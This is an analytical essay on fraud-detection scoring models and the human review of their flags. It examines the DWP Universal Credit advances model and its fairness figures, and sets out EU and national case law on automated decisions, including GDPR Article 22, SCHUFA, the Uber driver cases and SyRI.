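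The trial measured revenue but not harm to honest taxpayers. When inspectors did not audit a firm the score had selected, they may have spared an honest firm a long audit or let a dishonest one go, and nobody knows how often each happened. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* also reports that firms rated audits selected by the score less positively than other audits.

The same review reports a related problem in an Indian state, where models accurately identified "ghost firms", which exist only on paper so that their customers can claim false deductions. Yet inspections based on the models did not necessarily lead to more enforcement, because the models were trained on indicators that only roughly matched what the law can punish, and the audit teams lacked the resources to follow up. Michigan's agency, in contrast, had let its computer system issue fraud accusations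 based on evidence of overpayment but not of intent.

### When the official knows less than the rule

*Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), another study from Senegal, found that fixed rules did better at valuing property for tax than arrangements that left officials some discretion. Discretion made the results worse because officials didn't know enough about what the properties were worth, not because they were colluding with owners. Owners who faced the same tax bill did not mind whether an algorithm had decided it.

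The two Senegalese studies may have reached different results because the officials knew different things. A tax inspector who has dealt with the local construction trade for years may know which firms keep a second set of books, while a valuer who sees a house from the street may know little that isn't already in the register. Customs work in Paraguay suggests how much a good score can add where the records are informative. According to the International Growth Centre, results there suggest that a risk algorithm raises the share of inspected shipments that turn out to be fraudulent from 18% to 73% and cuts full inspections by about 70%. For every 100 shipments officials used to inspect, they would inspect about 30 with the algorithm and find about 22 fraudulent ones instead of 18.

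Of these cases, the Senegalese audits provide the clearest evidence that a human step changes outcomes, since the inspectors declined to follow the score. But they could ignore it without consequences for themselves, and doing so left the firm alone. In fraud screening, a flagged claimant usually goes without her money until a reviewer clears her claim, so a reviewer who does nothing leaves her unpaid. The Dutch official could not always clear a claim, because the law left him so little to decide.

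It remains uncertain how many honest people reviewers clear after a fraud model flags them. Michigan came closest to measuring this, and could have done so if it had also counted the people its investigators cleared and rechecked a sample of them. Agencies usually re-examine their accusations after a scandal, but they have no reason to reopen cases in which a reviewer approved the payment.

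## Does hiding the score from the reviewer protect claimants?

In blind review, the reviewer does not see the score or does not know that a model selected the case. The idea is that an honest person whom the model has flagged might fare better if the reviewer doesn't know about the flag. DWP uses blind review for requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. Its published figures suggest that officials clear many of the people the model wrongly flags, but they also show that some groups of claimants are far more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

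### What the official does not know

A DWP official who opens a high-risk request doesn't see its score, so he can't anchor on it. He can't assume that the score reflects information he lacks, or decide that a letter from the bank must be forged because the score is high. Nor can he count a change of bank details twice, once from the file and once through the score. He also has weaker grounds for suspicion than the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits. They knew that a family had a high score, but the request he is reviewing may be a control case that the model rated as low risk.

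The control cases help more when they make up a larger share of the queue. In the example of 100,000 claims, 23% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. If the agency added one unflagged claim to the queue for every flag, only 12% of the queue would be fraudulent. If it added one for every ten flags, the share would be 21%, and an official who suspected every claim in the queue would be reasoning much as if he had seen the flags. DWP withholds the scale on which it uses the model and doesn't give the share of control cases. Adding more control cases would also delay more honest claimants and take more of officials' time.

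Hiding the score also withholds evidence from the reviewer. In the second experiment with the online retailer's analysts, those who saw the score refused over a third fewer honest customers. An official who doesn't know about the model also can't learn where it tends to go wrong. If it flags too many people in their late fifties, he can't allow for that.

There is some evidence that DWP's officials judge the requests for themselves. Among the requests that the model referred to them in 2024/25, they refused applicants aged 55 to 65 only 0.58 times as often as those aged 35 to 44. If they refused every request that reached them, the two rates would be the same. However, DWP's assessment doesn't compare these officials with others who could see the score, so hiding the score may not be why they judge for themselves. The European recruiters and bankers often rejected a model's advice even though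 they could see it.

### Whom the model sends for review

DWP's fairness assessment of the model, published in July 2025, covers the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, with no more than one per claimant. It compares groups using two ratios. R is how often the model referred a group's requests to an official, relative to a comparison group. T is how often those referrals were correct, relative to the same comparison group. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the payment.

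Neither ratio measures the burden on honest claimants, but it can be worked out from the two together. Suppose the model refers 1,000 of every 100,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and officials refuse 30% of those referrals. They then approve the other 700, which the model had flagged wrongly. For people aged 55 to 65, R is 2.80 and T is 0.58, so the model refers 2,800 of every 100,000 requests, and officials refuse 17.4% of them and approve about 2,310. The older group is therefore wrongly referred about 3.3 times as often. In general, where p is the share of referrals that officials refuse in the comparison group:

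relative wrongful referral = R × (1 − T × p) ÷ (1 − p)

DWP does not publish p. A value of 30% is only an illustration and may be too high. Officials refuse flagged requests about 2.9 times as often as requests in a random sample, so a p of 30% would mean they refuse roughly 10% of the random sample, while DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error in advances is 7.5% of the money. The table therefore also shows results for a p of 10%.

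| Group | Compared with | Referred (R) | Refused once referred (T) | Wrongly referred, p = 10% | Wrongly referred, p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
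| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 hardly depends on the guess about p. Officials refuse fewer referrals in this age group than in the comparison group, so the ratio of wrongful referrals can't be lower than 2.8.

The table leaves out people aged 66 and over, for whom R was 49.24 and T was 0.23. DWP asks readers to treat these figures with caution. People of that age can get Universal Credit only through a younger partner or after moving from tax credits, an older benefit. They account for 0.1% of the requests. The model evidently handles this group badly, but the size of the error is uncertain.

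The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. Officials refused their referred requests about as often as those of UK nationals, and the small difference could be chance. If the officials were right, the model was about equally precise for both groups, and the higher referral rate reflects more fraud in requests from people who said they were non-UK nationals. This doesn't necessarily mean that non-UK nationals commit more fraud, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, as DWP points out. But an honest non-UK national was still more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to have a request held back.

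The officials may also have been wrong. Blind review hides the score from them, but they read the whole file and can presumably see that an applicant is foreign. If they ask for documents that recent arrivals struggle to obtain, some honest applicants will fail to produce them and be refused. Those refusals would make the model look as accurate for foreigners as for everyone else, even if it was not.

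DWP calls an outcome "good" when the two ratios move in the same direction. Couples pass this test because the model refers them less often than single claimants and officials refuse a smaller share of those referred. But if officials refuse 30% of the single people referred to them, they refuse only about 7% of the couples, and the model wrongly refers couples slightly more often than single people. Applicants aged 16 to 24 also pass, although the model wrongly refers them about one and a half times as often as those aged 35 to 44. The test ignores the size of the two ratios, so a model can pass it while placing an unequal burden on honest people.

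For most characteristics that British equality law protects, including sex and race, DWP has no results at all. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered its optional equality questions, and DWP does not analyse a characteristic if fewer than 70% have answered. The rule guards against misleading results, but it also means that DWP can't rule out discrimination of these kinds. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", as Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

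Even a fair official can correct only the decision to refuse, because by the time he reads a request, the model has already selected the applicant and her wait has begun. The median delay for approved applicants was only one day, but the median does not measure the longest waits, which matter most to someone with no money. An approved applicant also cannot challenge the selection through an appeal, because she has no refusal to appeal.

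Whether claimants are still paid during a review can matter more than whether the reviewer sees the score. DWP used to routinely suspend Universal Credit claims that its fraud detector flagged, and investigate afterwards. According to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, it stopped after complaints from claimants and elected representatives. This change probably helped honest claimants more than hiding the score would have, because a reviewer could only have restored their payments after they had already gone without the money.

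### When a refusal counts as proof

The main evidence that the model works is that officials refused requests flagged as high-risk 2.9 times as often as requests in a comparison sample. DWP builds this sample by combining random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". It must mean that it samples both groups at the same rate, so that the combined sample resembles requests as a whole. If half the sample were high-risk requests, its refusal rate would be at least half the rate for flagged requests, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

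Blind review makes this figure more credible. Reviewers who see the score might refuse flagged cases more often simply because of the flag. DWP's officials didn't know which requests the model had flagged, so they must have refused more of the flagged ones because of something in the files.

Officials may have refused claims that were not fraudulent. Suppose nobody commits fraud, but a third of applicants have no passport, and officials wrongly refuse one in five of them for that reason and approve everyone else. Officials would refuse about 7% of a random sample. If a model flagged only people without passports, they would refuse 20% of its referrals. By DWP's measure, the model would be three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud, even though there was none.

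The example is extreme, because real advances do involve fraud. But DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier advances, presumably including officials' refusals. If officials tend to misjudge certain claimants, the model can learn to flag similar people, and officials will then confirm its selections without seeing a score. Hiding the score prevents reviewers from deferring to it, but doesn't remove their earlier errors from the training data.

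When an official refuses an honest applicant, the refusal therefore counts as a success for the model. The applicant is also missing from the figures on delay, which cover only people whom officials approved. DWP could look for such applicants by investigating a random sample of refusals more thoroughly. It could also check what happened to refused applicants' main Universal Credit claims, which stay open after an advance is refused. If many of them later passed every check on the main claim, that would suggest officials had turned away honest applicants.

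Oddly, DWP reports this ratio but not the two refusal rates behind it. In December 2025 Peter Schofield, then its most senior official, wrote to the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending. He said that DWP could not give precise statistics on fraudulent requests for advances because it had no formal programme of random enquiries to measure them (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield, 2025). But DWP must know how often officials refuse requests in its random sample, because it needed that rate to calculate the ratio of 2.9. Perhaps the checks on that sample are not thorough enough to establish how much fraud there is, in which case they also cannot establish how well the model finds it.

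### Whether the savings justify the burden

DWP argues that it can't ignore fraud, and that demanding evidence from every applicant would burden all the honest ones. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 around 100,000 fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. DWP says the model has since helped to more than halve the problem. It cited these results, the human review and the short delays when it found "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running. It also admitted that the model was working less well than expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

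This is a good argument for checking some applicants rather than all of them. A day's delay for a minority is easier to bear than the face-to-face appointment everyone once had to attend. Any targeted check also has to treat people differently. The campaign group Foxglove's article *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying that "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". But the extra checks on people aged 55 to 65 are not well aimed at fraudsters, since officials approve a larger share of those applicants than of younger ones.

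The model's direct savings are small. In his letter, Schofield puts them at less than £5 million over three years, or under £1.7 million a year, from around 7,000 flagged requests that officials refused. If losses to fraud and error were at the top of DWP's estimate for 2024/25, £60 million, the model would have stopped less than 3% of the money at risk. Schofield argues that DWP's controls have indirectly prevented far more fraud. That may well be true, but he is referring to all of the controls and doesn't say how much of the effect comes from the model. The direct savings also include any money that officials wrongly refused to honest people.

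The number of honest people delayed to achieve this depends on the share of flagged requests that officials refused, which DWP doesn't publish. If they refused 30%, 7,000 refusals would mean they approved about 16,000 other requests after a delay. If they refused 10%, they approved 63,000. Trendall's article adds that a journalist asked DWP whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, and DWP did not say. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the same publication that such limited gains raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

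DWP faces pressure both to reduce fraud and to be more open about its algorithms. By December 2025, heads of the National Audit Office had qualified their opinions on the department's accounts for 37 years in a row because of the level of fraud and error. In March 2026, the Public Accounts Committee doubted that the government was making the best use of AI against fraud, but repeated a warning about how little the government discloses about its algorithms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026). The committee's chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said the advances model showed why departments need to be open if they want the public to trust these tools.

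DWP has slowly become more open. In 2023 a minister refused to publish the results of the model's trials, saying fraudsters could use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. When DWP later released a fairness analysis, it blacked out so much that readers couldn't tell which age groups the model wrongly targeted, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The 2025 assessment gives those figures, but the model's official transparency record still withholds 17 fields. Secrecy makes sense for the details that trigger a flag, since fraudsters could avoid them, but it is less clear how they could use the share of flagged requests that officials refuse.

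The committee has since received DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published on 3 September, which concerns an assessment of the model's effectiveness. The value of any such assessment depends on how it defines a correct referral. If a referral still counts as correct whenever the claim is refused, a higher ratio could mean that the retrained model finds more fraud, or only that it better predicts what officials will refuse.

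### A model for reviewing existing claims

DWP is now testing machine learning on a much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, in which staff check whether people already receiving Universal Credit are getting the right amount. The programme builds on earlier work to verify 900,000 awards DWP made under relaxed rules during the pandemic, as Stevens explains in *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*. Schofield told MPs that DWP expected the reviews to cost £300 million to £400 million a year and save £3 billion to £4 billion a year, according to the transcript of the Public Accounts Committee hearing, *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025).

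The new model would choose which claims staff review. DWP justifies it by the hope that it will choose better than existing methods. In 2023 the MP Jonathan Djanogly pointed out that the reviews were finding errors in about 30% of claims, no more than random sampling did, and asked why DWP was spending the money. A senior official replied that AI could achieve a "higher hit rate", according to Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias*.

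The Administrative Fairness Lab found that only 21% of reviews identify a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. This figure and the 30% may not measure the same thing, so the difference doesn't prove that reviews have become less accurate. But if 21% is right, nearly four in five people reviewed have correct payments, and they would still be the majority even if a model doubled the hit rate. The researchers fear that reviews cause these people needless stress, and want claimants to know more about why DWP selected them. DWP says it must keep some of the criteria secret.

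The researchers also warn that earlier DWP tools flagged too many older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2024/25 figures for advances support this for older and non-UK claimants, but not for disabled claimants. The model referred applicants who reported an illness only 0.37 times as often as others, although a reported illness is not the same as a disability.

DWP promises that its staff will make every decision in these reviews and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs poorly. These promises leave open whether staff will see the score. Hiding the score may achieve less here than it does for advances, because a claimant can be overpaid through an honest mistake. If DWP trains the model on past reviews that found errors, the model may learn to select people whose earnings or households change often. A reviewer who could not see the score would find real mistakes in many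 of their claims and still have to work out which claimants, if any, had meant to deceive.

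## When does European law treat the score as the decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article does not apply when a human reviewer really makes the decision. An organisation that promises that a person makes every decision may still be making decisions the law forbids if its reviewer only signs off on the score.

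The word "right" is slightly misleading, because the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. The court explained this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

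The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. Under Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision "may include a measure". Freezing an account can therefore count as a decision even if nobody has yet concluded that its owner committed fraud.

Refusing someone a benefit she is legally entitled to has a legal effect, and so does cancelling her contract. Whether another effect is "similarly significant" is a matter of degree. In joint guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities consider whether a decision could seriously change a person's circumstances, affect her for a long time or exclude her from something. Closing her only bank account would surely qualify, but delaying one card payment by an hour probably would not. Article 22 protects only human beings, so a company can't rely on it when an insurer suspends its payments.

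Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR also covers the automatic approvals that most screening systems give. Unlike the EU's separate data protection law for police and prosecutors, it doesn't require a legal effect to be "adverse". On this reading, an agency would be wrong to say it makes no automated decisions on the grounds that a person handles every refusal, though people who are paid promptly have little reason to sue.

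Most disputes are about the word "solely". According to the same guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the model's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. After the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner added that the reviewer needs enough time to question the machine's suggestion. A reviewer with two and a half minutes per flag may not meet these conditions, even with full authority to clear a claim.

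However, these guidelines do not bind courts, and they leave much unresolved. They don't specify how often a reviewer must disagree with the model, which is sensible because an override rate means little without the model's precision. They also don't specify whether a reviewer who reads the whole file but seeks no new evidence has done enough.

### Does the law exempt fraud screening?

Even a solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under Recital 71, such a law could authorise these decisions for monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion.

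This exception covers fraud screening only if a legislature has passed a law that authorises the automated decision and lays down suitable safeguards. The CJEU says these must include at least the right to have a person intervene, to give one's side and to challenge the decision. The law must also require measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and the processing must still meet the GDPR's ordinary conditions, such as keeping data accurate and collecting no more than necessary.

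An agency could therefore refuse flagged claims automatically if a statute allowed it and gave claimants these protections. But a person would then intervene only after the refusal, and only if the claimant asked. Where most flags are wrong, as in the example of 100,000 claims, many honest claimants would lose their money because they did not know how to object.

### A credit agency that said it decided nothing

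A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked the company what data it held about her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

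OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who found no breach. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

SCHUFA, like a company that sells fraud scores, can say that it only advises, while the buyer can say that its own staff decide. The CJEU rejected this division in three steps that follow the conditions of Article 22.

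The CJEU first held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. It then found that the score rested solely on automated processing, because a computer had produced it. Nobody disputed this point. Finally, it asked whether the score significantly affected OQ. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the CJEU concluded that the score played a "determining role" and was itself a decision.

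The second step is the important one. Once the score counts as the decision, the relevant processing takes place at SCHUFA, where no person is involved, so the court did not ask whether the bank's employee had considered OQ's application properly. The employee matters only in the third step, as evidence of how much the score affects people. SCHUFA could therefore be making automated decisions even if the bank employs a conscientious loan officer.

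The court also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. A person subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about its logic. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision. The bank might have to give her the information but generally would not have it, so she would lose a right she could have used if one company had both calculated the score and refused her.

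SCHUFA's scoring could still be lawful if German law authorised it, a question the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide. That was doubtful, because the German provision regulated how companies use scores, not how an agency creates them. A law that lets banks use fraud scores might have the same weakness if a separate company calculates them.

### A fraud vendor and its analyst

Suppose a bank buys risk scores from a vendor. A bank analyst reviews each flagged customer and closes the account in 95% of cases. Whether the vendor has made the decision depends on how far the reasoning in SCHUFA extends beyond credit scoring.

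There is a good case that the ruling extends to fraud scores. A fraud score, like a credit score, is a probability calculated from personal data. The ruling covers scores that a third party uses to "establish, implement or terminate" a contract, and closing an account terminates one. A closure rate of 95% plausibly counts as "almost all cases". The same gap in protection exists here, because the vendor knows why the customer scored high and the bank may not.

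The ruling may not extend to fraud scores, because the court answered a question about credit agencies and the ability to pay. The court also took the lenders' strong reliance on the score as given and set no threshold, so it is unclear whether 80% would be enough. Many fraud vendors also have a different legal role from SCHUFA, which was a controller, meaning that it decided for itself why and how to use the data. A vendor that only runs a model on the bank's instructions is a processor, and the bank remains responsible. Article 22 may still apply, but to the bank, which makes the argument about a gap between two companies much weaker.

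The same score can be a decision if the bank receiving it always follows it, but only advice if the bank investigates first. The vendor therefore can't tell whether it has made a decision without knowing what the bank will do. It could ask the bank for figures on how it uses the scores, or require it by contract to investigate, but it would still depend on the bank's honesty.

The most serious difficulty is that a closure rate, like an override rate, means little unless we know the model's precision. An analyst who phones every customer and one who follows the score without reviewing the case could both close 95% of the accounts.

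The phrase "determining role" could be used to tell them apart. The score did not determine the outcome on its own if the analyst would have kept the account open had the customer explained herself, but it did if no explanation could have reached him before he closed it. On this reading, SCHUFA probably applies to a vendor whose flag an analyst upholds from the screen alone, and probably not to one whose flag only starts a real enquiry. But the CJEU did not draw this distinction, and a court could instead treat a 95% closure rate as enough to show a determining role.

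In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied that judgment outside credit. The country's public employment service had developed a system that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups, which affected the support they were offered. A lower court had found no automated decision because an adviser had the last word. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. It held that the adviser's last word did not rule out an automated decision if the adviser relied heavily on the computed chances, and that the lower court had to establish whether the adviser did.

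The Austrian ruling matters for public agencies that score claims themselves. The employment service scored jobseekers without a separate credit agency, so the reasoning can apply within one organisation. The ruling also limits the effect of SCHUFA, because the result again depends on proof of how staff use the score, and a claimant can't win merely by showing that a model existed.

### The Uber drivers and the symbolic review

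Dutch courts examined the reviewer's side of the same problem in cases about drivers whom Uber accused of fraud. Drivers from Britain and elsewhere sued in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there. Uber had closed their accounts, which ended their income from the app. They wanted to know what data the accusations were based on, and their right to that information again depended partly on whether Uber had made an automated decision.

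In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's account of its procedure, in which software detected signs of fraud, specialised staff in a risk team then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court concluded that this was enough human involvement. It also found that the automatic blocks Uber sometimes imposed during an investigation were too brief to have a significant effect.

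A month later, the same court reached what seemed to be the opposite conclusion in another case, which Uber did not appear in court to defend. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes the order of 14 April 2021, which required Uber to restore the drivers' accounts within a week because their dismissals rested solely on automated processing. Since Uber was absent, the judges had no evidence about the reviewers to weigh. The order therefore shows what a driver can win under Article 22 but gives little guidance on how much review is enough.

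The drivers who had lost in March appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in the EU agency's database, records that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence on the facts.

Two facts about the reviewers were especially important. They had no personal contact with the drivers before closing the accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. Uber also failed to explain the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, so the court could not tell whether they were able to judge the software's signals or could merely pass them on.

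Both courts considered the same reviewers and procedure. The district court relied largely on a description of how the risk team was supposed to work, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the team had done in these drivers' cases. The Court of Appeal's test is better, because requiring two people to agree adds very little if both see the same signals and neither contacts the driver. Expecting the second reviewer to agree may even give the first a reason to be less careful.

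However, the ruling does not require reviewers to interview the accused person in every case. The court weighed the facts together, and Uber lost partly because it had not substantiated its claims. A company with good records might show that its staff had examined a driver's trips thoroughly and had cleared other drivers the software flagged. But if the suspicion concerns something only the driver can explain, a review in which nobody asked her is hard to defend.

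The same court decided two companion cases that day, one of them against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator notes that Ola's drivers had asked about a "fraud probability score". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three judgments, reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information they needed to understand the decisions.

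A newer EU law, the Platform Work Directive, goes further for people who work through apps. It requires a human to take any decision to close a worker's account, and member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, notes that the directive covers decisions that automated systems merely support, and gives workers a right to human review of them. A driver whose account was closed could therefore get a second review without proving that the first was symbolic, though the second could be just as perfunctory.

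### When the flag only starts an investigation

Uber's drivers had lost their accounts, but many flagged people lose nothing at first because the flag only puts them in a queue. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague had to decide whether such a flag could by itself significantly affect someone.

The case concerned SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It combined data from several public bodies, applied a risk model that the government kept secret, and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating. Analysts at the labour inspectorate examined the model's matches before issuing a report. The government argued that a report had no legal consequences because an agency still had to investigate before it could stop a benefit or impose a fine.

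The court agreed that a report had no legal effect in itself but found that it significantly affected the person's private life. The government kept the reports in a register for up to two years and could pass them to the participating agencies. The people in the register generally did not know they were in it.

The court left open whether SyRI met the exact definition of an automated decision in Article 22, so its ruling does not make every flag an automated decision. It struck down the legislation for violating the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The law did not make the system open enough for anyone to verify how it worked or whether it discriminated.

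The court's caution is understandable. If selection alone counted as a decision, a tax authority would need specific legal authorisation every time a computer chose whom to audit. But a rule that selection never counts would also be hard to accept, because the families whose child benefit HMRC suspended after a travel match were harmed before anyone had investigated them. A better test is whether people keep their money while they wait for an investigation, since stopping someone's income is already a decision in practice. SCHUFA, which came almost four years after SyRI, defines a decision broadly enough to fit this view.

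The CJEU said more about the reviewer's task in June 2022, in case C-817/19. Belgium's League for Human Rights had challenged the national law implementing the EU directive on air passenger data. Under that directive, police units compare passengers' booking details with databases and fixed criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. An officer must review each match individually and by non-automated means before the unit passes it on, and the authorities may not take an adverse decision based only on the automated result.

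The court was worried about error rates. Officers who reviewed matches in 2018 and 2019 had rejected at least five out of six. If those rejections were correct, the system's precision was at most about 17%, slightly below the 23% in the example of 100,000 claims. Nobody knows how many of the officers' judgements were right, but the rejections suggest that they were not simply approving matches.

The court held that member states must give the officers clear and precise rules for the review, with objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime and whether the system has discriminated. The officers must document the review so that others can check it later. If the individual review and the automated result differ, the authorities should give preference to the individual review.

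It also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement. With such a system, it might be impossible to know why the program had picked a passenger, which would make the review pointless and the result difficult for the passenger to challenge. The GDPR contains no such ban.

These requirements do not directly bind banks or benefit agencies, because they interpret a law about air passengers. They are still useful for judging fraud review, because they describe what the officer must be able to do and do not merely require an officer to be present. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits without knowing why an application had scored high would have failed them, because they could not check whether the model had discriminated.

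### What a refused person can find out

Claimants who suspect that a score has decided their case usually can't see how the organisation works. The CJEU strengthened their position in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result.

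The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

A bank could explain a fraud refusal in the same way. It might tell a customer that it would not have flagged her if she had changed her address and bank details in different weeks. Unlike a score alone, this explanation would let her respond, for example by showing that she had moved house and opened an account nearby.

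It would also tell a real fraudster what to avoid. The court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. National law may not exclude the explanation whenever a business secret is at stake. Separately, the GDPR lets governments restrict access rights by law to prevent crime or protect public finances, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. A benefit agency covered by such a law could therefore disclose less than a credit agency.

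The ruling helps only people who are subject to an automated decision. If a reviewer really decided, the claimant can still ask for her personal data, but the organisation does not owe her this explanation of the model. An organisation therefore has a reason to describe a token review as a real one, since it then avoids both the prohibition and the duty to explain. The claimant needs information about the review to prove that it was token. Uber's drivers faced this problem and overcame it because the appeal court expected Uber to substantiate its account.

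### The plan to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. It would also let an automated decision count as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

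The Commission's proposed rewording of Article 22 may matter less than AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) suggests. That paper, from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban on automated decisions. But the proposal keeps the same three exceptions and allows such decisions only within them, which is how the CJEU already reads Article 22.

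The clause about contracts could have a larger effect. An online bank that automatically refuses customers with high fraud scores currently has to argue that automation is necessary, and its argument is weaker if an analyst could do the work. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if an analyst could do the work. *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026) reports a warning from Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the digital rights network EDRi that a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. The customer would still have the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. The change would have little effect on benefit agencies, because they generally rely on legislation rather than contracts.

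The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have changed position. Their first draft appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But its explanatory text also states that a company may automate a decision that a human could take, and should choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods. This text would preserve much of what the Commission wanted for contracts.

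The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The wording on Article 22 may have changed between May and then. The European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). It first has to settle more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's data protection and online privacy rules, which the privacy group noyb counted in its *Ranking*. The two institutions can begin negotiating only after Parliament has agreed its position, and the present Article 22 remains in force until they agree on a new one.

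## What do the EU AI Act, UK law and US law require of the reviewer?

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a reviewer really makes the decision. The EU AI Act covers some fraud models whether a person or the model makes the decision, and it regulates the conditions in which the reviewer works. Newer rules in Britain and California resemble Article 22 and don't cover decisions with real human involvement. The American and Canadian governments' rules for their own agencies are closer to the AI Act.

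### Which fraud models are high-risk?

The AI Act's main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose in Annex III. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. One example in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) closely resembles DWP's model for advances. Software flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud, and a case handler then assesses whether each claim is fraudulent. The Commission considers this system high-risk because a flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or refusal. The case handler's involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change the system's purpose.

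Banks face looser rules under the Act. Annex III also lists AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, but "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A card-payment model hardly needs this exception, because it estimates whether a payment is genuine, not whether the customer can repay a loan. The exception matters more to a lender that checks loan applications for forged payslips.

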